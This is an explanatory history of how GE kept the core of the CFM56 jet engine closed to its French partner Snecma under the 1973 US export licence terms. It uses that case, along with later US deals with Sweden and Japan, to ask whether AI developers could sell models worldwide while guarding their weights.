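# The CFM56 jet engine and its protected military core: a model for selling AI systems while guarding their weights?

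## The engine core, the bomber it came from and the question about AI weights

The CFM56 is a family of jet engines for medium-sized airliners and some military aircraft. General Electric (GE) of the United States and Snecma, then the French state's engine maker and now called Safran Aircraft Engines, sell it through CFM International, a company they set up in 1974 and own equally. It powers many Airbus A320s and the Boeing 737 models from the 737-300 of 1984 to the last before the 737 MAX. GE supplies the core, the hot middle part of the engine, and took its design from an engine it was developing for the B-1, an American strategic bomber. The US government at first refused to let GE export the core to France, but agreed in 1973 on condition that the French had no access to the core's technology.

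AI companies now face a similar problem. They want to sell to customers all over the world but would prefer to keep the most valuable part of their product, the model weights, to themselves. Whether the engine deal is a useful pattern for them depends on its details, starting with the engine itself.

### How a turbofan works

Every jet engine does three things to air. It compresses the air, heats it by burning fuel in it, and lets the hot gas expand. The expanding gas turns a turbine, a set of bladed wheels that works much like a windmill, and the turbine drives the compressor at the front. Whatever energy is left goes out of the back as a fast jet. RAND's *Military Jet Engine Acquisition* (2002), a study of what such engines cost, gives the basic equation:

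Thrust = (mass of air per second) × (speed of the air going out − speed of the air coming in)

The CFM56 is a turbofan, like nearly all airliner engines today. A large fan at the front takes in air, most of which flows around the inner machinery and out of the back without mixing with fuel. The rest passes through a low-pressure compressor and a high-pressure compressor into the combustor, where it burns with the fuel, and then through a high-pressure turbine and a low-pressure turbine. The high-pressure turbine drives the high-pressure compressor through one shaft, and the low-pressure turbine drives the fan through a second shaft that runs inside the first. NASA's *Turbofan Engine* defines the bypass ratio as the air that flows around the inner machinery divided by the air that flows through it. The ratio is roughly five or six for the CFM56 and about two for the bomber engine.

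A big fan saves fuel because thrust grows with the speed that the engine gives to the air, while the energy needed grows with the square of that speed. If an engine standing still on the runway moves four times as much air at half the speed, it produces twice the thrust with the same energy. Speed and slimness matter more in a fighter, so its designers accept a small fan and an engine that burns more fuel.

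The core consists of the high-pressure compressor, the combustor and the high-pressure turbine. Engineers build the fan, the low-pressure compressor and the low-pressure turbine around the core, and these parts form the low-pressure system.

### Why the core is the hard part

The main difficulty is heat. An engine gets more work out of its fuel if the gas enters the turbine hotter, and in most modern engines that gas is well above the temperature the turbine blades can survive. The blades also spin so fast that the forces on them slowly stretch the metal, and heat speeds up the stretching. According to RAND, manufacturers protect the blades by casting each one from a nickel alloy, in recent engines as a single crystal, and coating it with an insulating ceramic. They also send cooler air from the compressor through passages inside the blade. Some of this air leaks out through small holes and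 forms a protective film over the surface. Even so, parts in the hot section often last only half as long as those in the cold section.

The compressor is also difficult, because its last stages need small blades with complicated shapes that can withstand high temperatures, and the whole core has to run smoothly from idle to full power.

The core is often a fairly small part of the engine, but it is very expensive to design. RAND puts the cost of developing an engine from scratch in the billions of dollars. To avoid that cost, manufacturers usually build a derivative engine, with a new fan and low-pressure turbine around a core that already works. The new engine can look nothing like the original, as when a core from a supersonic bomber ends up behind the large, quiet fan of an airliner.

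GE designed the F101 in 1970 for the B-1 bomber. The engine produced about 30,000 pounds of thrust with its afterburner, which sprays extra fuel into the exhaust, and gas reached its turbine at about 1,400 °C. President Carter cancelled the bomber in 1977, but the Air Force revived it in 1981 and went on to buy 469 of the engines, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Adaptive Engines* (2012). Without the afterburner, the F101 became the F118, which powers the B-2 stealth bomber and, in another version, the U-2 spy plane. GE also developed the F101 into the F110 for the F-16 fighter, and the CFM56 belongs to the same family.

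This versatility meant that military research could also bring civil benefits, but it posed a problem for a government trying to guard the core, because anyone who learned to make it for an airliner would be a good part of the way to making a bomber or fighter engine.

### Why GE and Snecma needed each other

Around 1970 both companies wanted to build what the French called a "ten-ton" engine, with about 20,000 pounds of thrust, the right size for a twin-engine short- or medium-haul airliner. The American firm Pratt & Whitney dominated this market with the JT8D, an older low-bypass design that powered the Boeing 727, the early 737 and the DC-9.

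Snecma had few prospects beyond the M56, a preliminary design on which it was making no progress. *Snecma*, Hartmann's French history of the company's early partnerships, says the board had to admit in 1970 that the firm depended on one customer, the French state, and one ageing product, the Atar fighter engine. Hartmann counts France among only four countries that could build powerful jet engines in 1965, but Snecma's attempts to develop new engines from the Atar's core had failed.

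GE, by contrast, had a superb core but no medium-sized airliner engine to put it in. It had returned to the airliner business only in 1968, with the much larger CF6. In *'Bowled Over With A Feather'*, GE's own account of how the partnership began, Kennedy (2019) says that GE was already studying the GE13, an engine built around the F101 core, when three Snecma executives proposed a joint project over drinks in Boston in April 1970. The two firms already knew each other because Snecma was making parts for the CF6.

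Flanigan told President Nixon in his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for International Economic Affairs* (1973) that the new engine would cost about $350 million to develop. Neither GE nor Pratt & Whitney seemed willing to pay for it alone, and both thought they needed a foreign partner to be sure of selling abroad. By then the US government had spent about $100 million on the part of the B-1 core that the civil engine would use. American taxpayers had therefore largely paid for what GE was contributing, which partly explains why Washington wanted a say.

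Accounts differ on whether Snecma turned down Pratt & Whitney or the reverse. According to a sponsored history FlightGlobal published in 2024, Snecma passed over Pratt & Whitney, which was committed to the JT8D, and Rolls-Royce, which had just gone bankrupt. Hartmann writes that Snecma offered a half share to both Pratt & Whitney and GE in the spring of 1971, and that Pratt & Whitney declined while GE, the weaker of the two in the civil market, accepted. Hartmann's version is less flattering to Snecma and probably closer to the truth, at least about Pratt & Whitney, which had little reason to help build a rival to its own best-selling engine.

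### Who makes what

The two companies divided the engine along the edge of the core. CFM International (1996) sets out the split:

| Part | What it does | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and low-pressure compressor | Take in the air and begin to compress it | Snecma |
| High-pressure compressor | Does most of the compressing | GE |
| Combustor | Burns fuel in the compressed air | GE |
| High-pressure turbine | Drives the high-pressure compressor | GE |
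| Low-pressure turbine | Drives the fan and low-pressure compressor | Snecma |

GE also supplies the main fuel control and is responsible for integrating the whole design. Snecma supplies the accessory gearbox and designs the engine's installation on the aircraft. Both companies assemble finished engines, GE near Cincinnati and Snecma at Villaroche, outside Paris. They split the revenue equally, and each pays its own costs from its half and keeps the rest. FlightGlobal notes that each also owns the intellectual property in its own part of the engine.

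This division of work suited secrecy well. To design a fan and a low-pressure turbine, Snecma had to know what the core would take in, what it would give out and where it would bolt on. It had no obvious need to know the shape of the cooling passages inside a GE turbine blade. The boundary between the two companies' work could therefore also mark what was kept secret. For engines assembled in France in the early years, GE staff joined the two halves behind a locked door.

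### Five years without an order

The first engine ran in June 1974, but nobody bought it. By early 1979 the partners had spent more than $500 million on the project, according to *How legendary astronaut Neil Armstrong helped launch the CFM engine* (Kennedy, 2019). One GE manager recalled being told to get ready to pack up the files for storage. CFM International says on its fiftieth-anniversary page that the venture was two weeks from cancellation.

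New American noise rules rescued the CFM56. Owners of the Douglas DC-8, a noisy four-engined airliner of the first jet generation, needed quieter engines to keep flying it. In 1979 United, Delta and the freight carrier Flying Tiger chose the CFM56, and the first contracts covered 60 aircraft. The US Air Force then picked it for its KC-135 tankers, which returned the bomber's core to military use. CFM International still describes the Air Force as its biggest customer. Boeing made the CFM56 the only engine on the 737-300 in 1981, and Airbus offered it on the A320 from 1984.

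The CFM56 went on to sell far more than the partners had planned. In 1973 GE had offered Washington a royalty of $20,000 per engine and expected to pay about $80 million in total, which implies sales of around 4,000. By 1999 orders had passed 13,000, worth about $65 billion, according to GE Aerospace's *CFM Marks 25th Anniversary, Delivers 10,000th Engine At 1999 Paris Air Show* (1999). AviTrader's *More than 33,400 CFM56 engines delivered to date* (2019) gives the total delivered twenty years later. The same two companies now make a successor, the LEAP, but Safran's *CFM56 & LEAP* reports that about 29,900 CFM56s had not been scrapped at the end of 2025 and that they still power more than half of the flights in their part of the market.

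Noise rules and the growth of low-cost airlines flying 737s contributed a great deal to the engine's success, alongside the 1973 compromise. But the closed core plainly did not stop the engine from selling, which makes the case interesting to anyone who wants to sell a product worldwide while keeping part of it secret.

### Weights, and the question

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more.

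Training sets the weights. The developer starts with random weights, feeds in a piece of text and has the program guess the next word. It then measures how wrong the guess was and nudges each weight in the direction that would have made the guess better. It repeats this over trillions of words, then runs further rounds that reward good answers and completed tasks. Training a leading model occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and accounts for much of the cost.

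Running the model is much simpler than training it, because the weights no longer change. The program turns a user's question into numbers, combines them with the weights through multiplication and addition to produce a word, and repeats the process for the next word. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, even if they have never trained one and don't know how.

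The weights are thus the obvious candidate for the "core" of an AI product. They are very costly to produce, and the same set can run a customer-service tool, a programming assistant or a system for military analysts. Their developer would like to sell to banks, hospitals and governments worldwide without any outsider obtaining a copy. GE and its foreign partner, Snecma, seem to have managed something similar with the F101 core, selling engines worldwide and splitting the revenue equally while keeping the core protected.

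How well the core was protected depends on whom the protection was meant to stop. Snecma was a partner whose engineers worked right next to the core. An airline buys the whole engine, including the core. A foreign intelligence service would steal what it wanted. Rules that restrict a partner may do nothing to stop an airline or an intelligence service.

The answer also depends on what there was to steal. An airline that owns a thousand CFM56s still cannot make one, because the engines do not come with the design methods or the skill needed to cast their blades. A stolen set of weights is a working model that the thief can copy without limit. If the core stayed safe mainly because engines are so hard to make, and only partly because of the terms agreed in 1973, then adopting similar terms would give an AI developer only the less effective part of the engine's protection.

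## The export licence, refused in 1972 and granted in 1973

GE needed the American government's permission to send the core of its F101 bomber engine to France, because the law treated the core as military technology. According to CFM International's timeline, GE and Snecma agreed to work together on a ten-ton engine in November 1971. At the time, GE was considering contributing less advanced technology from its CF6 airliner engine. Then the Air Force announced a new transport aircraft, with money for an engine of about the same size. GE feared that if it lost that contract, it would have only a mediocre medium-sized engine to sell. In August 1972, it applied for a licence to export the F101 core.

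### The refusal

The application rose quickly through both governments. Aviation Week (1972) reported on 21 August that the decision had reached presidential level in France and the United States. The Office of Munitions Control, which handled military export licences at the State Department, recommended refusal. On 19 September the White House refused the licence in National Security Decision Memorandum (NSDM) 189. The Nixon Library describes NSDMs as formal statements of presidential decisions and of what the departments had to do about them. Nixon's administration issued 264, many of them on Vietnam or nuclear arms talks, so a joint venture between two engine makers was an unusual subject for one.

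Accounts differ on why the licence was refused. Flanigan, Nixon's assistant for international economic affairs, later cited national security. According to Kennedy, George Shultz, the treasury secretary, objected that the licence would give a foreign government critical, publicly funded technology years before the F101 entered service on the B-1. *GE Gets OK To Build Jet Engines With French* (1973), a New York Times story reprinted in The Cincinnati Enquirer, gives two economic reasons, that American taxpayers had paid for the engine and that sharing the work with a French company would create fewer American jobs than building the whole engine at home and exporting it. According to FlightGlobal's sponsored history, the Defense Department worried that the technology would fall into Russian hands.

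Flanigan's version deserves the most weight because he was writing privately to the president who had made the decision. But all four reasons could be true, and each calls for a different remedy. Locks and guards might keep the Russians out, a later export date would help the Air Force stay ahead, a royalty could repay the taxpayer, and making the core in Ohio would protect jobs there. The 1973 terms included something to address each concern.

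Some people at the time also suspected that the US government refused the licence in revenge for a lost aircraft sale. In August 1972, the Swiss army had recommended buying 60 American A-7 attack aircraft after a fly-off against the French Mirage Milan. The Swiss government then bought neither, and Americans blamed French lobbying. The link to the engine is only speculation, and the US government had enough other reasons to refuse.

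### GE's compromise

In early 1973 GE unofficially sent the government a revised plan. The original plan was to send the core to France in 1973 for assembly with the French parts. GE now offered to delay sending it until late 1974, to take charge of integrating the engine, and to carry out the most sensitive tests in the United States.

Whoever integrates the two halves of the engine needs to know how much air the core takes in at each speed, how close its compressor is to stalling, and how quickly the fuel control can respond when the pilot opens the throttle. If GE did this work, most of that data could stay in Ohio. For tests, engineers fit a development engine with sensors that measure temperatures and pressures deep inside it, and the readings show how near the parts are to their limits. A Snecma engineer with access to those readings could learn things that would be hard to work out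 from the finished engine.

The delay was a different kind of protection, because it gave the Americans more time to improve on the core before anyone in France could study it but did nothing to hide it. The extra time was fairly modest. Flanigan told Nixon that the compromise would still release the core three years earlier than Defense usually allowed, so the department's normal practice would have kept it in the United States until about the end of 1977.

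GE had its own reasons to offer these terms. Snecma was a partner on this engine but could become a competitor on another, so GE would have wanted to protect its design methods even if the government had not cared. AI developers likewise have a commercial reason to guard their weights, even without government pressure. But GE also badly wanted the deal, and the Defense Department did not think the company should judge how much protection was enough.

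### State, Defense and the White House

On 24 April 1973, senior officials met in the White House Situation Room to prepare for Nixon's meeting with the French president, Georges Pompidou. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Senior Review Group Meeting*, Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, complained that the engine was the one issue Pompidou was "bugging us on". Flanigan replied that he was waiting for an Air Force paper on GE's compromise, and that if the terms were acceptable the United States should be forthcoming.

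Flanigan was wary of sharing technology. A few minutes earlier he had argued against offering France American centrifuges for enriching uranium, a field in which the United States was well ahead, and had said that the country should not repeat what it had done in aerospace. Yet within weeks he recommended that Nixon approve the engine.

The State Department wanted to grant the licence as GE now requested it. Flanigan's memorandum does not give State's reasons, but the strongest are easy to infer. France was an ally, Pompidou had taken a personal interest in the engine, and his government needed an answer for its own aviation planning. Kissinger had just given a speech on relations with Europe and wanted a serious dialogue with the French, which a second refusal, delivered at a summit, would have started badly. GE had already agreed to keep the most sensitive work in American hands. A further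 agreement on security would take time to negotiate and would show the French that Washington did not trust them.

Defense preferred to refuse the licence and keep pressing for an all-American engine. The best argument for its position is that no government can take back a design once foreign engineers have understood it. Other kinds of help are easier to stop. In March 1973 Nixon told Defense to give the French missile programme some limited assistance, and a year later, with relations souring, Defense planned to freeze or slow that work, according to the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*, a collection of declassified papers. Defense could not have done the same with the engine core if Snecma had already learned to make it. Similarly, an AI developer can stop answering a customer's questions but cannot take back weights it has handed over.

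Defense also thought GE's plan lacked adequate physical safeguards. The core would be in a factory owned by the French state, so a promise from GE would offer limited protection. If the licence had to be granted, Defense wanted the French government to guarantee the safeguards in a formal agreement.

Snecma's military business gave Defense another reason for caution. Its Atar engine powered Mirage fighters, which France sold to many countries, including Libya. At the April meeting, William Porter of the State Department said the French had "a helluva strong export policy" and would be very hard to stop from selling aircraft. Nobody in the published minutes connected this with the GE deal, but if Snecma had mastered the F101's core, much better engines could have ended up in fighters that the United States had no say over.

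Flanigan argued that a second refusal by Nixon might leave the United States with no new engine and encourage the Europeans to form a consortium and build one without any American share. Neither GE nor Pratt & Whitney seemed willing to pay the $350 million alone, and both were looking for foreign partners anyway. Congress showed too little support for an all-American programme to fund the next generation of military engines, from which civil versions could later come. Flanigan accepted that American firms might lose some of their traditional market under the deal and that Snecma might become a stronger competitor in the long run, but he thought this better than the likely alternative.

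The disagreement with Defense was thus largely about whether anyone would pay for an all-American engine. Flanigan was probably right that nobody would. The CFM56 went five years without an order, and a single company paying the whole cost might well have given up.

The danger of a European consortium is harder to judge. Snecma's own attempts at a modern core had failed, and Rolls-Royce, the obvious European firm to supply one, had gone bankrupt in 1971. A European engine would have taken many years and a great deal of public money. But European governments were already spending such sums on Concorde and Airbus, so Washington could hardly rule one out.

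### What GE offered to pay

Officials also disagreed about how much of the government's research money GE should repay. Such repayment, known as recoupment, was already normal for arms exports. The Defense Department had been recovering research costs on weapons sales to foreign governments since 1967, according to *Military Exports* (1995), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

The government had spent about $100 million on the relevant part of the core. But GE's existing contract for the bomber engine entitled the government to recover only the research costs that applied to foreign commercial sales, which Flanigan estimated at $45–50 million over the engine's life. Including American sales would raise the figure to $75–80 million. Some officials thought GE should pay at least that much because the government was releasing the core so early.

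GE's royalty of $20,000 per engine would raise about $80 million if the company sold the 4,000 or so engines it expected. That was roughly what it would owe if the contract covered domestic sales too. Defense wanted about $100 million, half of it before GE had sold a single engine and the other half as a royalty. Flanigan gives no rate for that royalty, but $12,500 per engine would have raised the second $50 million from 4,000 sales. If neither arrangement had a ceiling or an end date, the two compare like this:

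| Engines sold | GE's offer | Defense's request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $50 million |
| 2,000 | $40 million | $75 million |
| 4,000 | $80 million | $100 million |
| 6,667 | $133 million | $133 million |
| 13,000 | $260 million | $212.5 million |

Defense wanted a quarter more money than GE offered at the expected level of sales, but the two plans differed more in who bore the risk. GE's offer gave the taxpayer nothing if the engine failed, while Defense's plan required the partners to pay another $50 million at the start, a seventh of the development budget, for an engine that had no customers. Defense's plan would have looked prudent in early 1979, when the project was close to collapse, although the extra payment might also have helped to end the project.

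Defense had little power to insist on a larger repayment. The government could not openly refuse a licence on the grounds that the repayment was too small. It could make approval conditional on a satisfactory contract, but GE already had a valid one, and nobody could force the company to pay more than that contract required, so its offer was fairly generous.

GE also argued that the government would save $180 million over the life of the programme, because military and civil engines would share the cost of developing the core. The principle is reasonable, since a fault found in an airliner engine can lead to a better part for the bomber. But the figure came from the company that wanted the licence, Kennedy reports it without showing how it was calculated, and nobody seems to have checked it.

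### What GE actually paid

Histories of the CFM56 sometimes give $80 million as the price of the licence, but that figure is a forecast. No total for GE's actual payments seems to be public, and the surviving details are consistent with very different totals.

If the $20,000 royalty had applied to all of the more than 13,000 engines ordered by 1999, GE would have owed over $260 million. But Kennedy describes it as a payment on each engine sold "for several years". The first CFM56s entered service only in 1982, so a royalty that ran for a fixed period from 1973 might have raised very little. American consumer prices also more than doubled between 1973 and 1982, so unless the contract adjusted for inflation, $20,000 was worth less than half as much by the time the engines were flying.

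GAO records that in 1992 the Defense Department stopped recovering research costs on companies' direct commercial sales, to make American firms more competitive. It is unclear whether that ended any royalty still due on the CFM56.

The US Air Force also bought many of the engines. By 2000 it had ordered more than 1,797, according to GE Aerospace's *USAF Expands KC-135R and RC-135 Fleets with New CFM56-2 Engine Orders* (2000). A royalty on those engines would have come to about $36 million, nearly half of the $80 million forecast. GE would have had good reason to add the royalty to the price, in which case the government would have been paying the royalty to itself.

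Whatever the royalties totalled, they were small compared with the business the licence made possible. The orders GE Aerospace counted in 1999 averaged about $5 million per engine, so by then the $20,000 royalty would have been 0.4% of the price. The government gained more as a buyer of the engine, which made its tankers quieter and more economical, than it could have expected from the royalty. None of the sums officials argued over in 1973 included that benefit.

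### Reykjavik and the final terms

Shortly before the summit, Flanigan gave Nixon three options. Nixon could grant the licence as GE had requested, which State wanted. He could grant it subject to an agreement on the physical security of the technology. Or he could tell Pompidou that the Americans were still studying the question and would decide after the summit, as Defense advised. Flanigan recommended the second option. Kissinger, Shultz and budget director Roy Ash agreed, and Nixon chose it.

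Shultz gave his support even though, in Kennedy's account, he had objected to the licence in 1972 because France would get the core years before the bomber entered service. GE's delay partly addressed this objection, though a gap of several years remained.

Nixon and Pompidou met in Reykjavik on 31 May and 1 June 1973. Pompidou had insisted on putting the engine on the agenda, but Nixon seems to have had little interest in it; Jack Hope, a consultant to the White House science office, recalled that the president "couldn't have cared less about this". Nixon had larger matters to discuss, including American help with the French nuclear programme, which he offered Pompidou on 1 June. According to the State Department papers, he told Pompidou that the offer came with no political conditions.

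Washington attached conditions to an airliner engine but not to its nuclear help for France. It had decided that an independent French nuclear force served American interests, but it had no similar wish for a stronger French engine industry. The contrast suggests that the Americans worried less about what France's own armed forces would do with the core than about competition from Snecma and where the technology might go after it reached France.

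Nixon formally approved the licence on 4 June, in NSDM 220. The State Department's historians list two conditions: an agreement with France on physical security and protection of the technology, and an understanding that France would not seek new tariffs on American aircraft entering the European Community. Neither condition is a payment. The changes since GE's first application were as follows:

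| | GE's plan in 1972 | Terms in June 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Core goes to France | 1973 | Late 1974 |
| Integration of the engine | GE not in sole charge | GE in charge |
| Most sensitive tests | France | United States |
| Security of the core | No agreement between governments | Agreement with France required |
| Aircraft tariffs | No undertaking | France not to seek new ones |
| Repayment of research money | $45–50 million expected under the B-1 contract | GE offers $20,000 per engine, about $80 million |

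Pompidou left the summit with something closer to a promise than a licence, although popular accounts say Nixon granted the licence there. Three weeks later GE's Paris spokesman, Claude Lomas, told reporters that the company was still waiting for it. He said GE would make the core in the United States and ship it to France, where the French company would complete the engines. The technology would then be "shared and still protected", he said in the story carried by The Cincinnati Enquirer.

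The security agreement was Defense's main gain. GE's plan had covered when the core would leave and who would do the sensitive work, but GE could not bind the French government. The agreement made France responsible for protecting the core on its own soil, so a breach would have involved two allied governments as well as two companies. This was probably a stronger deterrent than any penalty in a commercial contract, because the French state owned almost all of Snecma and wanted many other things from Washington.

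The tariff undertaking did nothing to protect the core. Flanigan had proposed seeking it whichever way Nixon granted the licence. France could not set the European Community's tariffs by itself, but it could press the other members to raise them, and it had a motive because it was a leading partner in Airbus, which had flown its first airliner the previous October. Boeing and the other American aircraft makers had the most to lose from a new tariff, so Nixon was using GE's licence to win a concession for other companies. AI developers that need government licences to sell abroad could likewise find that a licence depends partly on trade disputes unrelated to their models.

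The newspaper story mentions contracts for two nuclear power stations, which the French state electricity company had just awarded to GE, as another possible benefit of the decision. It also notes that Pratt & Whitney, GE's rival, had owned about 11% of Snecma since 1959. Pratt & Whitney would therefore share in Snecma's profits if the new engine succeeded.

The promised jobs took longer to arrive. Gerhard Neumann, the head of GE's engine business, told the Cincinnati paper that the deal would have no measurable effect on employment at the nearby Evendale plant for two years and that he expected extra hiring there in 1977. This forecast was optimistic, because nobody ordered the engine until 1979.

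GE kept roughly to the promised dates. The companies signed their agreement in January 1974, and the first complete engine ran at Evendale on 20 June. The second went to France and first ran there on 13 December, ten days before the B-1 bomber's first flight. Once the core was in France, its secrecy depended on how well the French government and GE's staff kept to the security agreement.

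## How the core was kept closed to the French partner

GE built each core in the United States and shipped it to Snecma's plant in France, where it went into a locked room. Snecma's employees, including its president, René Ravaud, could not enter. The French parts were brought to the room as a front section with the fan and a rear section with the low-pressure turbine. GE employees inside joined both sections to the core, and the engine then came out for finishing.

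Only these rules and the door kept the core closed. The core had no special casing, and a mechanic with the right tools could have opened it. The ban did not reflect personal distrust of Ravaud. According to Kennedy, GE's Gerhard Neumann wrote in his autobiography that he and Ravaud "clicked from the very first moment we met".

Most of what is known about the room comes from a New York Times report of March 1975, and later recollections agree with it. The text of the security agreement between the two governments does not seem to be public. The partners' 1976 engineering paper, *CFM56 Turbofan Engines*, confirms that security was a formal part of running the programme, and covers it alongside the division of work, communications and control of the interfaces where one company's parts met the other's.

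The room handled very few engines in those years. According to the same paper, four were on test in 1976, two in each country. GE could easily spare a few fitters for work on that scale.

### What Snecma had to know

A locked door could not keep everything about the core from Snecma, because its engineers had to design parts that fitted. No list of what GE told them seems to have survived in public, but the layout of the engine settles most of it:

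| Where the parts meet | What Snecma needed | What GE could keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the core | Airflow, pressure and temperature at each speed; positions of the bolts | Shapes of the compressor blades |
| Centre of the core, where the fan's shaft runs through | Width of the passage, heat around the shaft, loads on its bearings | Design of the discs and the outer shaft |
| Back of the core | Pressure, temperature and swirl of the gas coming out | Turbine alloys, coatings and cooling passages |
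| Drive to the accessory gearbox | Speed of the core's shaft and the power the gearbox could take from it | Inner workings of the main fuel control |

The fan's shaft is the awkward case because it has to pass through the core, which Snecma could not see. It connects Snecma's fan, in front of the core, to Snecma's turbine behind it. The partners could still treat the passage through the core as a tube of known width and temperature.

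Some secrets can be worked out from the joints alone. The high-pressure turbine exists to drive the high-pressure compressor, so the energy it takes out of the gas roughly equals the energy the compressor puts into the air. Hot combustion gas holds about 15% more heat per degree than the air in the compressor, which gives a simple estimate:

Gas temperature entering the turbine ≈ gas temperature leaving it + 0.87 × temperature rise in the compressor

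Suppose, in round numbers, that air enters the core at 100 °C and leaves the compressor at 500 °C, and that gas reaches Snecma's turbine at 850 °C. The gas must then have entered GE's turbine at about 850 + 0.87 × 400, or roughly 1,200 °C. Snecma needed the temperatures at the core's inlet and at its own turbine for its design work. It could estimate the temperature at the compressor's exit from the compressor's pressure ratio, which engine makers usually advertise. This calculation ignores friction and cooling air, but a good engineer could correct for both.

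So the seal could not hide how hot GE's core ran, but it could hide how GE's blades survived the heat, which was a much more valuable secret. Lasserre (2005), in *Un demi-siècle d'aéronautique en France*, a history by French officials and engineers who had worked on engines, explains that for a long time calculation alone could hardly produce a working part. Each manufacturer improved its own earlier hardware in small steps. A company that knew the right temperature but had never built parts that ran close to it still had most of the work ahead.

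Conversation was harder to control than drawings. Engineers at the two companies had to talk constantly with their counterparts to make the two halves of the engine fit. In Alesi and Joyez's *La saga du CFM 56*, a set of slides on the engine's history, Pierre Alesi of Snecma fondly remembers his counterpart at GE, a Methodist pastor and "grand technologue" named Melvin Bobo. An engineer like Bobo could have given away more over lunch than Snecma would have learned from a glimpse of the core, so GE had to rely on its staff to know what they could say.

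### How the rules loosened

The date GE first let Snecma's staff into the room does not seem to be on record. According to one anonymous recollection, the rule lasted for many months of development work, which is vague but suggests it was temporary.

Judging by the production figures, the room was probably no longer in use by the mid-1980s. After the first order in March 1979, Ravaud had a new assembly shop and test stands built at Villaroche. The partners delivered 300 engines in 1984 and nearly 900 in 1991, according to Alesi and Joyez, and each company was due to assemble half. France would therefore have assembled about three engines a week in 1984 and eight or nine in 1991. GE could have kept a team of fitters in a locked room to work on all of them, but that would have been expensive.

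It would also have achieved little. Airlines were flying the engine from 1982 and had to maintain it. The French air force had chosen it for its tankers, according to CFM International's *Success Built On Commitment* (1996), so the French state was about to own complete engines, including their cores. Snecma also handled sales and support for half the world, and its staff would have struggled to help airlines with an engine whose core they had never seen.

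The technology was also ageing. The Defense Department's normal practice would have allowed the core's export from about the end of 1977, so the strictest rules mattered most in the three years or so before that. More engines, more owners and older technology are probably enough to explain why the rules changed, though none of this proves it.

Today the partners are much more open with each other about technology, including the kind of turbine knowledge that the door was there to protect in 1974. FlightGlobal, in an article sponsored by the venture, describes their engineering teams as open "by necessity". Kennedy adds that they now work together on ceramic matrix composites, heat-resistant materials used in the turbines of the newer LEAP engine.

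Ownership has changed much less. Each company designs, certifies, makes and documents its own modules and owns the rights to its own technology. GE still assembles the core and ships it to Villaroche as a unit. The partners also don't share their costs or supplier terms with each other.

National Academies Press' *Competitive Assessment of Technology*, an American assessment from the mid-1980s, rates Snecma's work on the CFM56 as up to the best American standards. But it finds gaps in Snecma's technology for advanced compressors, combustors and high-temperature turbines, the three parts of the core. Snecma's next fighter engine, the M88, was about eight to ten years behind the latest American ones.

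This is what one would expect if the core had stayed closed to Snecma, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because Snecma might have learned a good deal and still needed ten years to use it. Lasserre credits France's success in civil engines mainly to skills from its own military programmes. Former officials and Snecma engineers would prefer that explanation, but no leak from the locked room seems to have become public.

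### Sweden and Japan

The United States drew a similar line in later deals with friendly countries. In 1978 Sweden wanted to help make an American engine for the B3LA, a light attack aircraft it was planning. It was considering GE's F404, Pratt & Whitney's F100 and the British RB199. Jimmy Carter had announced a policy of restraint in arms sales in 1977, so an American engine needed an exception. The *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* recommended one, and Carter approved it in September 1978.

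Sweden could expect to make at most 35–40% of the F404's parts. It could not make any high-temperature or high-pressure parts, the most valuable in the core, until the United States was ready to release that technology to NATO, to which Sweden did not belong. Sweden also could not begin producing the engine until American forces had it in service, and it could use the engines only for its own armed forces.

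The arms control agency told Carter that Sweden would buy a European engine if he refused. Flanigan had cited a similar prospect in 1973 as a reason to say yes to France. Vance listed Sweden buying a European engine among the reasons for refusing, because the extra business might persuade the Europeans to cooperate with American restraint.

Japan's case was more contentious. In the mid-1980s it planned to design a fighter, the FS-X, with no American help except on the engine. The US government pressed Japan to develop a version of the American F-16 jointly instead, and the two governments signed an agreement in November 1988. Japan would pay the estimated $1.2 billion development cost, and American companies would get 40% of the work.

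According to GAO's *Review of the FS-X Program* (1990), Japan would receive finished engines for the development aircraft, with only the data needed to choose and install them. The US government might later release information on how to make some engine parts, but it ruled out the hot section and the digital fuel control. GE had kept the same two areas to itself on the CFM56, making both the core and the main fuel control.

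The Americans also withheld the F-16's flight control source code, the human-readable version of the software that shows how it works. Japan could accept this or write its own code. For the radar, the radios and several other systems, Japan would receive only interface data, which describe how the aircraft's computers communicate with each other.

Japan already had experience of such limits. When it began building the F-15 fighter under licence in 1978, some of the most advanced equipment came in "black boxes" that its engineers could install but not open, according to *The dangers of sharing knowledge with friends* (2024), a history of the FS-X dispute. Japan also helped make a Pratt & Whitney engine, but in 1989 the Americans were still withholding the technology for its hot section and fuel control. That restriction lasted at least ten years, probably much longer than the one at Villaroche.

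Guarding the core also meant guarding its suppliers, because a foreign company could try to get the technology by buying one. In 1983 Nippon Steel agreed to buy an American firm that made powdered metal alloys for GE's and Pratt & Whitney's engines. No law clearly allowed the Defense Department to stop the sale, so the Air Force classified the alloy process instead. That shut Nippon Steel out, and the seller withdrew.

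The rules for Japan became stricter over time, while those for Snecma loosened. *The dangers of sharing knowledge with friends* reports that General Dynamics, the F-16's maker, agreed in January 1989 to share engine know-how and source code. Members of Congress and the Commerce Department then objected that Japan would use what it learned to build airliners. Commerce and Defense drew up a list of data to withhold, and by 1990 GAO had reported that no engine design data would go to Japan during development. American officials had come to see Japan as a serious industrial rival. They had worried about Snecma too, but GE would receive half the revenue from whatever Snecma helped to sell.

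### Why the seal held

GE could keep the CFM56's core closed largely because the core is a separate unit that connects to the rest of the engine at only a few points. GE could describe those connections and say little about what was inside. The FS-X, a Japanese fighter based on the F-16, shows how much this separation matters. Japan could install a finished engine without knowing how to make it, but redesigning the F-16's wing required wind tunnel results and other design data, so the Americans had to hand over some of that data.

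GE's own staff did the work that would have exposed the core. General Dynamics also expected to send up to 70 people to its partner's country, but their duties included explaining technical data and advising on design. GE's fitters only had to join the parts together, preferably while explaining as little as possible.

Snecma also had good reasons to accept the rules. It would receive half of the revenue, owned its half of the design, and badly wanted to enter the American market. The French state had promised a repayable advance of 1,250 million francs, more than $200 million at the time. Snecma was eager to work with GE's hot section, but it could make a great deal of money without understanding it. Japan, by contrast, was paying about twice as much for each FS-X as an F-16 would have cost, and its trade ministry wanted the project largely for what its engineers would learn, so a sealed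 engine was a much worse deal for Japan.

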